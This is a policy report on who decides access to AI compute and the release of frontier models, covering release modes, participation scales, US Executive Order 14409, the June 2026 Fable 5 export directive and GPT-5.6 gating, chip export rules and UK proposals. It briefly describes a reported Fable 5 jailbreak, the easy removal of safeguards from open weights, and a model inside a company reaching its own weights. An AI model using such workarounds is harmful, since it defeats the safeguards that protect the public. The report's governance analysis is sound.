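# Participation in Decisions on AI Compute Access and Frontier Model Release

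## What is decided, who decides, and what counts as participation

Compute is the specialised chips, data centres and processing time that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few governments and companies decide who may obtain large amounts of compute. They also decide whether developers release frontier models, in what form and to whom. Many people affected by these decisions have no part in them, including researchers who cannot get computing time and members of the public who bear the risk of misuse. Proposals for including them range from a right to comment in writing to binding votes by citizens.

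### Why chips can be controlled and weights cannot

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because authorities can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and because very few firms supply it.

Large AI computing sites can be detected because of their size. Amazon's cloud division announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips (Nvidia's leading data-centre processor at the time), which would draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Sites like that need permits and power connections, and most are visible in satellite images. Because chips are physical, whoever holds one can cut a user off from it, and a chip busy with one customer's job cannot run another's. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using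 lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

A regulator can measure an owner's stock of chips and estimate what the owner could train with it. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations per second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would perform about 8 × 10^18 operations per second, reaching 10^25 operations in about two weeks and 10^26 in a little under five months.

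Sastry and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the method. Satellite images show a data centre but not what its chips are computing, so a regulator needs reports from the owner, which raise privacy problems. Training spread across many sites would be harder to spot, and some narrow models with dangerous abilities may need little compute. Running one copy of a finished frontier model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training it takes tens of thousands. Control over chips therefore works best on training and mass deployment, and does little to stop someone who has obtained the model from running a single copy.

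That copy is a file of weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that drive the model's behaviour. Anyone who downloads the file can pass it on at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily and that the resulting risks cross borders.

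### Release modes

Publishing weights is only one way to release a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, interface, downloadable and fully open. Four modes are enough to describe most decisions on frontier models.

Under internal use, only the developer's staff and systems run the model. This still carries risk because, as Sastry and colleagues note, a model running inside a company with weak security may have easier access to private code and data, including its own weights.

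Under gated release, the developer, a government or both choose who can use the model. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI, on security grounds, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer.

With general access through an interface, anyone who accepts the terms, and usually pays, can use the model. The developer keeps the weights and can monitor, refuse or withdraw service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example, and OpenAI's GPT-5 as one that users could also fine-tune (train further for their own purposes).

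The last release option in the range is to publish the model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1. Developers who publish weights often withhold the training code and data, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source.

Developers can restrict access to a model much more effectively through an interface than through a download, because a download stays restricted only as long as every recipient keeps the file private. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academics and others whom it approved case by case. A week later the weights had leaked onto a public file-sharing network (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023).

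A developer can widen a narrow release later, but it cannot narrow a release once it has published the weights. Outsiders who want a say over open weights therefore need it before publication, whereas decisions on interface access can still be corrected afterwards. This irreversibility does not make open release a mistake in general. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by experts from companies, universities and civil society, found no compelling evidence that any major company had published an open model that it clearly should have withheld. The statement described that judgement as tentative, and it concerned the models of mid-2024.

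### Six decisions and their usual owners

Governments make most decisions about compute access, which are of three kinds. Export permissions determine whether a buyer in another country may receive advanced chips or the machines that make them. In public compute allocation, an agency or computing centre divides time on a publicly funded machine among applicants. Regulatory thresholds set the amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties.

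The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's 2025 frontier AI law uses the same figure. These thresholds use training compute as a proxy for risk to determine which developers owe the regulator information and precautions, but they do not by themselves forbid anything. Sastry and colleagues consider training compute a good rough guide to the risk of general-purpose frontier models but a poor one for some narrow capabilities.

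Developers usually decide whether to release a model, to whom, and in what form. Bateman and colleagues observed that a small number of for-profit companies had made most of the release decisions on highly capable models, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms largely in private. They also described these decisions as value judgements, because a developer that acts on imperfect information is also acting on its own tolerance for risk. This is important to the case for participation because experts can narrow the estimate of a risk but cannot settle how much risk other people should accept.

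| Decision | Body that usually takes it | Where an outsider can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Export permission: may this buyer receive the chips? | National export-control authority | Written comments when the authority changes a rule; rarely any opening on a single licence |
| Public allocation: who gets time on a public machine? | Funding agency or computing centre, often with expert reviewers | As an applicant or reviewer, or on a users' committee where one exists |
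| Regulatory threshold: above what amount of training compute do duties apply? | Legislature, or an agency to which it has delegated the power | Hearings and consultations while the text is in draft |
| Whether to release a model | Developer, in some cases after a government review | As an external tester, if the developer or government grants access |
| To whom to release it | Developer, sometimes with a government | As an applicant for access |
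| In what form to release it | Developer | Public calls for comment on policy towards open weights; seldom on a particular model |

Most of these opportunities to participate suit people who want something from the decision, such as a licence, computing time or early access. People who would only bear the consequences have fewer ways to take part.

The division of labour in the table is changing, at least in the United States. An executive order of June 2026 led to a government review of models before release, under a framework that the administration had still not published in October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Some developers want the state to have more power. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a government able to stop or discourage developers from deploying a model when the risk of catastrophe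 is significant. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies also assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). His proposal would move the first release decision to before any customer sees the model. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's proposals of the same month include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. However, moving a decision from a company to an agency or an auditor does not give the public a part in it.

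### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies often claim to be democratising the technology. Seger and colleagues found four different aims behind the phrase.

Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use, through lower prices or simpler interfaces. Democratising development means helping more people build and adapt AI systems, through shared models, grants of compute, or collaborations such as the one in which more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year building BLOOM, a language model covering 46 languages. Democratising profits means spreading the money, for instance through taxation or a "windfall clause" under which a company binds itself to donate part of any extraordinarily large profit. Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is built, used and shared.

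Seger and colleagues argue that the first three aims all concern access, whether to a model, to the means of building one or to the proceeds. Access can help or harm, and its value depends on whether the people it affects would want it. Governance therefore takes priority, because only a decision process that includes those people can establish what they want. Seger and colleagues would prefer a company to say "broad accessibility" rather than "democratisation" if it means only that anyone may use its product.

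Their example of an AI system for drug discovery shows how the aims can conflict. Suppose a company has trained a model that proposes new drug molecules. The people who would benefit directly from running it are mainly pharmaceutical researchers, a small group, while others could use it to design toxic chemicals. If the company publishes the weights, it democratises use and development about as far as anyone can, but it also makes that decision alone, on behalf of everyone a chemical weapon might harm.

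Now suppose the company first puts the question to a panel that represents the affected population, and the panel chooses to license the model to supervised laboratories. Far fewer people can run the model, but far more have had a say in the decision, and the resulting medicines can still reach any patient who needs them. The panel might equally have chosen open release, and then the aims would not have conflicted. But the panel can choose restriction only if it meets before the model is published.

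Defenders of open weights reasonably reply that access itself brings influence. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, justified the open release of his company's image generator by saying that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. A group that holds the weights can adapt a model to its language and needs without asking anyone. This gives real power over what happens after release, but only to those with the skill and compute to use it. It gives people harmed by someone else's adaptation no say over the release.

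The argument for putting governance first also has a difficulty, because someone must decide whose preferences count, and no existing electorate matches the people affected by a model that crosses borders. Seger and colleagues suggest panels drawn by lot from a region or the whole world, but do not claim that such a panel would have authority over any government.

### Two scales of influence

"Participation" covers arrangements that give people very different amounts of power. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) presents the oldest widely used scale, based on US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, mainly the urban renewal scheme Model Cities. The bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation, in which officials try to win people's support or "cure" them. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism,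 in which people may be informed, heard or even allowed to advise, but officials still make the decision. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, transfer real power to citizens.

Arnstein's cases show the differences between the upper rungs of her ladder. She classed Philadelphia as a partnership because residents held five of eleven seats on the policy committee, and no plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and negotiated any differences. In New Haven, a neighbourhood corporation had delegated power, with eleven of twenty-one seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant to hire its own staff. Even there, the city council kept a final veto, so Arnstein counted no Model City as citizen control.

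A more recent scale, the Democracy Levels framework, deals with AI directly. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, ask how much of a decision a "unilateral authority", such as a company or a regulator, has handed to a democratic process. They define such a process by a kind of equality among its participants at an essential stage. The levels run as follows:

- L0: the authority decides alone.
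- L1: a democratic process informs the authority, which interprets the results as it wishes.
- L2: the process produces a decision ready to carry out, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance.
- L3: the result binds the authority, provided that it is feasible and within the remit.
- L4: the authority commits itself in advance to start a binding process whenever a stated condition occurs.
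- L5: democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place, under a system of checks and balances.

One organisation can make different decisions at different levels. Ovadya and colleagues imagine an AI company that makes release decisions at L2 and decisions about how a model should behave at L4. They also assess the quality of a process separately from its power, including whether participants represent the population and understand the issue. For example, the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts bind the company, which puts them at L4, but the board was not designed to represent the public.

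When an agency publishes a draft export rule and invites written comments, the comment period counts as consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. It has the informing role of L1, but strictly it leaves the decision at L0 because the participants do not count as equals at any stage. A chip maker's legal team and a single citizen may both write, and the agency decides how much weight to give each comment.

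An advisory panel usually belongs one rung higher, at placation, but drops to manipulation if its members only endorse a finished plan. The panel reaches L1 if its members represent the affected population and deliberate on equal terms. It would reach L2 only if its recommendation, for example on a release, took effect by default.

A binding vote is delegated power, or citizen control if the voters also run the programme. It is at L3 if the authority decides when to hold it, and at L4 if an event, such as the completion of a new frontier model, triggers it. However, a process called a vote may not give participants this power. At one New Haven meeting, an official asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic and the other parts of a proposal they had not helped draft. Arnstein classed this as a misuse of consultation.

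Neither scale shows how high a given decision should be placed on it. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an authority to an uninformed or unrepresentative process can lock in a bad decision. Arnstein's ladder, which a four-tier "Right to AI" model has since adapted to AI, also contrasts powerless citizens with powerful officials, which she admitted was a simplification. The ladder fits AI compute poorly in this respect, because the outsiders who respond to a draft chip rule include some of the richest companies in the world. Giving outsiders more influence can therefore give more to companies that already have plenty.

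### Five positions on who should decide

Supporters of government control want the state to decide, because they see compute and frontier models as national security matters and because the state can compel obedience. Supporters of control by developers and technical bodies would leave decisions with the people who know the systems best and can act fastest, under shared standards and outside testing. Advocates of stakeholder consultation would let the deciding body keep its power but require it to hear from people and organisations with a recognised interest, or to draft rules with them. Advocates of citizens' assemblies would have a panel, chosen by lot to mirror the population, hear evidence and then recommend or decide. Advocates of a compute commons would have the users of shared machines make and enforce the rules themselves, guided by principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom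 drew from long-lasting commons.

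## Government control on grounds of national security

Supporters of government control argue that when a developer releases a model that can find flaws in hospital or power-grid software, the developer earns the revenue, but other people suffer most of the damage if an attacker uses it. In their view, how much of that risk the public should accept is a value judgement, and an elected government has a better claim to make it than a company that profits from the release.

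Governments also have information that companies lack, because intelligence agencies learn which weaknesses hostile states are looking for and which public systems contain them. The agencies cannot share this with a company's whole safety team, let alone a panel of citizens, without risking a leak. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites a public example of such knowledge from October 2026, when the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, described rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

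A government can also act within hours and force a firm to comply. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign access to a new model, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Voluntary arrangements carry no such power, and the House of Commons select committee points out that they guarantee neither access to a model before release nor action if a company and public experts disagree about its safety. Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports evidence that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

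Finally, a government answers to voters or a legislature, and even companies that would lose freedom under government control use this argument. According to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, OpenAI has said that democratically accountable standards and independent checks would be better than letting laboratories largely write their own rules. The article adds that expensive testing requirements would also favour companies that can afford them.

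Critics of particular procedures often accept much of this case. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, concedes that security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades, but objects to how the US government does it. Supporters of government control count secret evidence and fast decisions among its advantages, but both make it harder for voters and legislators to check what officials have done. How well a government can combine them with accountability depends on the procedure.

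### The procedure under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14409* (2026) instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up the following procedure, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department:

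1. **Benchmarking.** Agencies develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. **Designation.** The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. A developer can ask for an answer while its model is still in development.
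3. **Government access.** The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
4. **Early access for partners.** The developer and the government together select the partners. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
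5. **Wider release.** The order leaves this to the developer. It sets no length for the partner stage and gives no official a power to refuse release.

Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, so a developer that follows every step may keep the public waiting much longer than 30 days. Press accounts, however, often describe the 30 days as a review before general release. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote of early access for up to 30 days "before broader release".

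The procedure is also narrower than the order's title, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", might suggest, because designation depends on cyber capability alone. A model that could help design a pathogen but was unremarkable at hacking would not qualify. The order sets no training-compute threshold, unlike the European and Californian laws described earlier.

A clause in the order's section on frontier models provides that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already hold under other laws. That includes export-control law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after the president signed the order. The order therefore does not rule out all mandatory licensing, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as doing so. When reporters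 asked about OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a White House official also cited the order as proof that companies need no permission.

The agencies had 60 days to complete the benchmarking process and the framework, a deadline that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives as 1 August. On 5 August De Mooy reported that the White House now intended to keep the framework secret, and Conner found it still unpublished in October. As of December 2026, the only firm public record is therefore the order itself, which directs agencies to design a framework but does not contain one. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies met their deadline, where the threshold lies or whether the NSA director has designated any model.

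### Two interventions in June 2026

The government intervened in two releases while its agencies were still designing the framework. In the Anthropic case, export controls lasted 18 days and general access was suspended for 19 days, based on the start given in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and the end given in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Press accounts are less exact, ranging from two weeks in Fortune (2026) to roughly three in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

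*OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reported the opening of the GPT-5.6 preview, and OpenAI confirmed the general release date to Axios. The Information first reported what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Directive arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern time; Anthropic disables both models for all customers | |
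| 24 June | | Altman tells staff that the government has asked for a limited preview |
| 26 June | Commerce Department lets a small vetted group use Mythos 5 | Preview opens to around 20 companies |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models | |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | |
| 9 July | | General release |

Mythos 5 is the more capable cybersecurity system, and Fable 5 is a version of it with added safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public only days before the directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Under US export law, letting a foreign national use a controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it (a "deemed export"), which makes such a ban possible. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that this could also apply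 to contractors and to company software that automatically sends requests to the model.

The measure was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans.

The reason for the directive is still disputed. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details. As the company understood it, officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that thousands of hours of testing before launch, by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and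 others, had produced no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

That is the company's account, and it had a commercial reason to play down the flaw. The government may have known of something worse that it could not disclose. The settlement does not show who was right. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026, citing Bloomberg). By the time his department lifted the controls, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. A company whose main product was offline would probably have accepted these terms whether or not the original concern was serious.

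Anthropic complied without going to court. It did not deny that the government should be able to stop a release, but argued that this power should come from a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

OpenAI received a request, rather than an order, to limit its next model release. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI limited all three versions of GPT-5.6, including Luna, which it had designed for speed and low cost.

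Accounts of who chose the first users do not quite match. The Decoder quotes a memo in which Altman wrote that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *Scoop* quotes the White House official as saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". These statements can all be true if OpenAI proposed the names, officials could object, and no law required the company to comply. The accounts do not show whether officials turned anyone down.

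OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but Cybersecurity Dive quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders. No published evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI. However, the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models offline, and both the Mondaq commentary and De Mooy doubt that a company in that position felt free to refuse.

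The two cases support part of the argument for government control, since officials acted fast and the companies obeyed. They support the claim about accountability much less, because Congress had not voted on the review of models and neither intervention followed a published standard. They also cannot show whether the delays prevented any attack, since that would require knowing what would have happened if the models had stayed available.

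### How chip export rules are made

The Commerce Department used its legal power over exports to control hardware before it used that power against Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security, require a licence to export a listed technology. To make a general rule, the Bureau usually drafts the text, consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and publishes the rule in the Federal Register. The Act exempts it from the usual duty to invite public comments first. It often issues an "interim final rule", which has legal force before the comments arrive.

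Licensing is a separate and more private process. An exporter applies to the Bureau, and the other departments review the application. If they disagree, the case moves up through interagency committees and can eventually reach the president. The law protects the applicant's information, so outsiders normally learn about an individual licence only if the company or an official mentions it.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to manage the world's access to AI compute in this way. President Biden's administration issued it a week before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three groups:

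- The United States and 18 allies and partners, among them Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, would have had nearly free access to advanced chips.
- Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, would have remained almost entirely shut out.
- Most other countries would have faced a national ceiling, with larger amounts available to data-centre operators that met US security conditions.

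The rule counted chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The standard ceiling for a country in the middle group was 790 million for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in under five months, by the estimate in the previous section. A country at the ceiling would therefore have had enough chips for a frontier training run of that period, but not for many at once.

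The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover published weights or ordinary use of a model through an interface. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and barred foreigners from using Fable 5 at all, by letter and without a published threshold. The Mondaq commentary calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

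The Bureau published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025 and gave the public 120 days to comment. Companies' main duties were to begin on 15 May, the day the comment period closed. Anyone could comment, including the governments and universities of countries subject to a ceiling. Nvidia also attacked the rule publicly. The comment period did not decide the outcome. On 13 May, two days before it ended, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

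The reversal can be read as a success for democratic control, since voters had elected a new administration that changed a contested policy. It also shows how little the comment process constrained either administration. The first put the rule into force before reading the comments, and the second abandoned it before all the comments had arrived. On the scales described earlier, this was consultation at most, and one executive branch still made the decisions on compute for most of the world.

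The Bureau's narrower controls, introduced in October 2022 and tightened in October 2023, remained in force after the rescission. They require licences for sending powerful data-centre chips to China and a number of other countries. The strictest controls generally apply to chips with a performance score of 4,800 or more, about a third of an H100's. The Bureau also considers performance relative to chip area, so that makers cannot avoid the controls by selling smaller chips.

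Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to fall below the threshold, with a score of about 2,400. In April 2025 the Bureau nevertheless told the company by letter that it needed a licence. These "is informed" letters impose a licence requirement on a named company without changing the published rules, and according to the Mondaq commentary, the Bureau is using them more often. They suit an emergency because companies can design chips to avoid a published threshold. However, only the recipient is sure to hear of a letter, and nobody gets to comment on it.

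In January 2026 the Bureau again changed its general rules on advanced chips bound for China. It had presumed that it would refuse licences, but under the new rule it considered applications case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and limited memory speed, including Nvidia's H200. The exporter had to show, among other things, that the sales would not leave American customers short and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. Within nine months, the US government had moved from blocking a weaker chip by letter to considering sales of a far stronger one. A foreign university planning a computing centre would find it hard to predict what it could buy under such changing rules, though supporters of government control can call this flexibility.

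### The US procedure against De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wrote five questions about the framework that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. They concern coverage, time limits, selection for access, appeal and public reporting. She aims to distinguish a governance process with published thresholds and deadlines from discretion based on relationships and politics.

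De Mooy agrees that some of the tests should stay classified. A published benchmark would show attackers which cyber abilities the NSA worries about most, and a developer could tune its model to score just below the threshold. She would still publish the types of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA director reaches a decision. A developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will be subject to review.

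The order meets this standard only in part. It names cyber capability as the criterion and the NSA director as the decision-maker. A developer can also ask privately about a model it is still building, which partly addresses De Mooy's concern about prediction, but a hospital that plans to build a service on the model cannot ask.

A published compute threshold would be easier for everybody to use, but De Mooy accepts it only as a first screen. Developers can keep a training run just under the threshold, and more efficient algorithms achieve the same capabilities with less compute. Further training after the main run can add dangerous capabilities at little cost. She would therefore combine the threshold with capability tests, reassess models after major changes, and consider whether the developer plans to publish the weights.

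De Mooy wants a maximum period for government review, after which release goes ahead unless the government names a legal power to stop it and gives its reasons. De Mooy also wants each review to end in one of five fixed outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law.

As written, the order comes close to her default, since it gives nobody the power to stop a developer in the voluntary framework from releasing its model at any time. GPT-5.6 still went through a partner stage with no announced end date. Altman had hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks" later and got it after 13 days, but the order would not have prevented a three-month wait.

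According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had access by August, with no published criteria for joining them. She calls this selection an industrial policy without accountability and considers it possibly the most consequential part of the process. A bank that can use a new model to search its own software for flaws weeks before its competitors gains an advantage. Researchers, small firms and civil society groups rarely have the standing to negotiate for a place.

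The government's best reply is that early access is defensive. Those who run critical systems need time to repair them before attackers can use the same model, and publishing the list of recipients would show attackers which operators did not yet have access. The order elsewhere directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate, so it was not written only with large technology firms in mind. But the government could publish its selection criteria and still keep the names secret. A small utility could then see whether it qualified, and Congress could ask whether the list matched the purpose. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot distinguish a sound defensive choice from capture.

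The order provides no way to appeal. It sets up no review body, and under its closing clauses it creates no right that a party could enforce against the government. De Mooy asks for a written explanation with narrow redactions, a stated way to have the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority.

Export controls are compulsory, so officials cannot argue, as they can about a voluntary procedure, that nobody needs a right of appeal. The 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, although plaintiffs can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. According to the Mondaq commentary, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued over the Anthropic directive because its Canadian teams lost access to the models. Anthropic regained its licence-free status by negotiating with the department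 that had taken it away.

**Public reporting.** De Mooy cites reports that, days after the president signed the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models. She asks for annual figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, an unclassified summary for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction. Under her proposal, officials who fail to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and continued failure would send the arrangement back to Congress for renewal.

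Secrecy is hardest to defend here because attackers would learn little from a statement that, for example, the government reviewed six models and restricted one. In the summer's two cases, the public's information came mainly from Anthropic's statement, OpenAI's announcement and leaks to journalists. If a company had chosen not to disclose a delay, the public could have remained unaware of it.

By this measure, the US procedure gives outsiders almost no part in release decisions, and it gives Congress little more. Most of De Mooy's remedies would require officials to explain their decisions afterwards, without slowing an emergency order or revealing a classified test. Developers would gain the most, since they would receive the notices and bring the appeals. Her proposals for published figures and access criteria would help everyone else, though neither would give the public a vote or a seat.

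### The UK committee's statutory alternative

*Guardrails for growth*, which the Commons committee published on 18 November 2026, also recommends that the state decide, but under powers set out in statute. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a respected testing body, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. The committee lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including no defined risk thresholds, no legal powers to examine models and no power to halt deployment. It calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

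The committee would divide the work among three bodies. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. The Institute would supply technical evidence. A new and separate regulator would enforce the limits. Society for Computers & Law reports that this regulator would have legal powers to make developers submit their safety claims to outside checks, halt dangerous training runs or tests, hold back or ban a release, and take a service offline if nobody can control its risks. A material change in a system's abilities or safeguards would trigger a new assessment.

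The UK regulator could openly refuse a release, whereas Executive Order 14409 disclaims that power and leaves officials to rely on requests or export law. The regulator's remit would also be broader than the order's, beginning during development and extending beyond cyber capability. Another difference is that the committee pays particular attention to open weights and asks for stronger safeguards before any irreversible release.

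The committee's proposals also come closer to satisfying De Mooy. The committee holds that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them. Its proposals would make incident reporting mandatory and protect whistleblowers, which would give Parliament sources of information besides ministers and companies. Former employees of AI companies told the committee about commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns.

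However, developers don't yet have to follow any of the committee's recommendations. Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already called for legislation in September in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which put more emphasis on discrimination, privacy and redress. At the end of November the government was still relying on persuasion. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation. He also announced that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to try to agree international guardrails.

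Even a strong British statute would have limited effect, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside the reach of British law. A UK regulator could keep a service off the British market, but it could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights that anyone in Britain could download. The committee therefore considers an international convention necessary alongside domestic law and has opened a call for evidence on one.

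The committee's plan gives the public influence mainly through elections and through Parliament's questioning of ministers. This is more influence than the US procedure offers, because a minister who must defend a published limit in the House of Commons can lose the argument there. But the plan would not involve anyone from outside government in individual release decisions. Voters choose a government on many issues at once and have no separate vote on how much AI risk to accept.

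## Control by developers and technical bodies

Developers were deciding how to release risky language models years before governments took much interest. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The staged release gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to study each version before the next came out. But OpenAI alone decided when to release each version, and its decisions didn't bind other researchers, some of whom published a replica of the full model while OpenAI was still withholding it.

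In 2022 Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed giving outsiders a regular role in these decisions. A researcher who wanted access to a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on) would apply to a review board. The board would weigh the benefits and risks and make a recommendation, but the developer would make the final decision. The proposal did not lead to an industry-wide board. Some of the designs under debate in 2026 would go further by letting outsiders block a release.

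### The case for leaving it to those who understand the models

A developer knows things about its model that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as what data was used to train it, how it behaved in testing and how customers are using it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists seven safeguards that he thinks only the developer can take primary responsibility for. They include checking training data for security weaknesses, making the model harder to jailbreak and monitoring for illicit requests. Even if an agency requires these safeguards, the developer's engineers have to implement them.

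Legislators also struggle to keep up. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly. He adds that many legal thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability after the main training run. A technical body can revise its tests much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests updating tests perhaps every quarter at first and replacing any that models have outgrown.

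Technical control might also protect developers and their customers from ad hoc political decisions. According to TechCentral, the body that Hassabis proposes would have tested Fable 5 against a published protocol before launch and handled later flaws through a managed repair process rather than a sudden export directive. But the government would keep its export powers, so an administration could still act outside the protocol.

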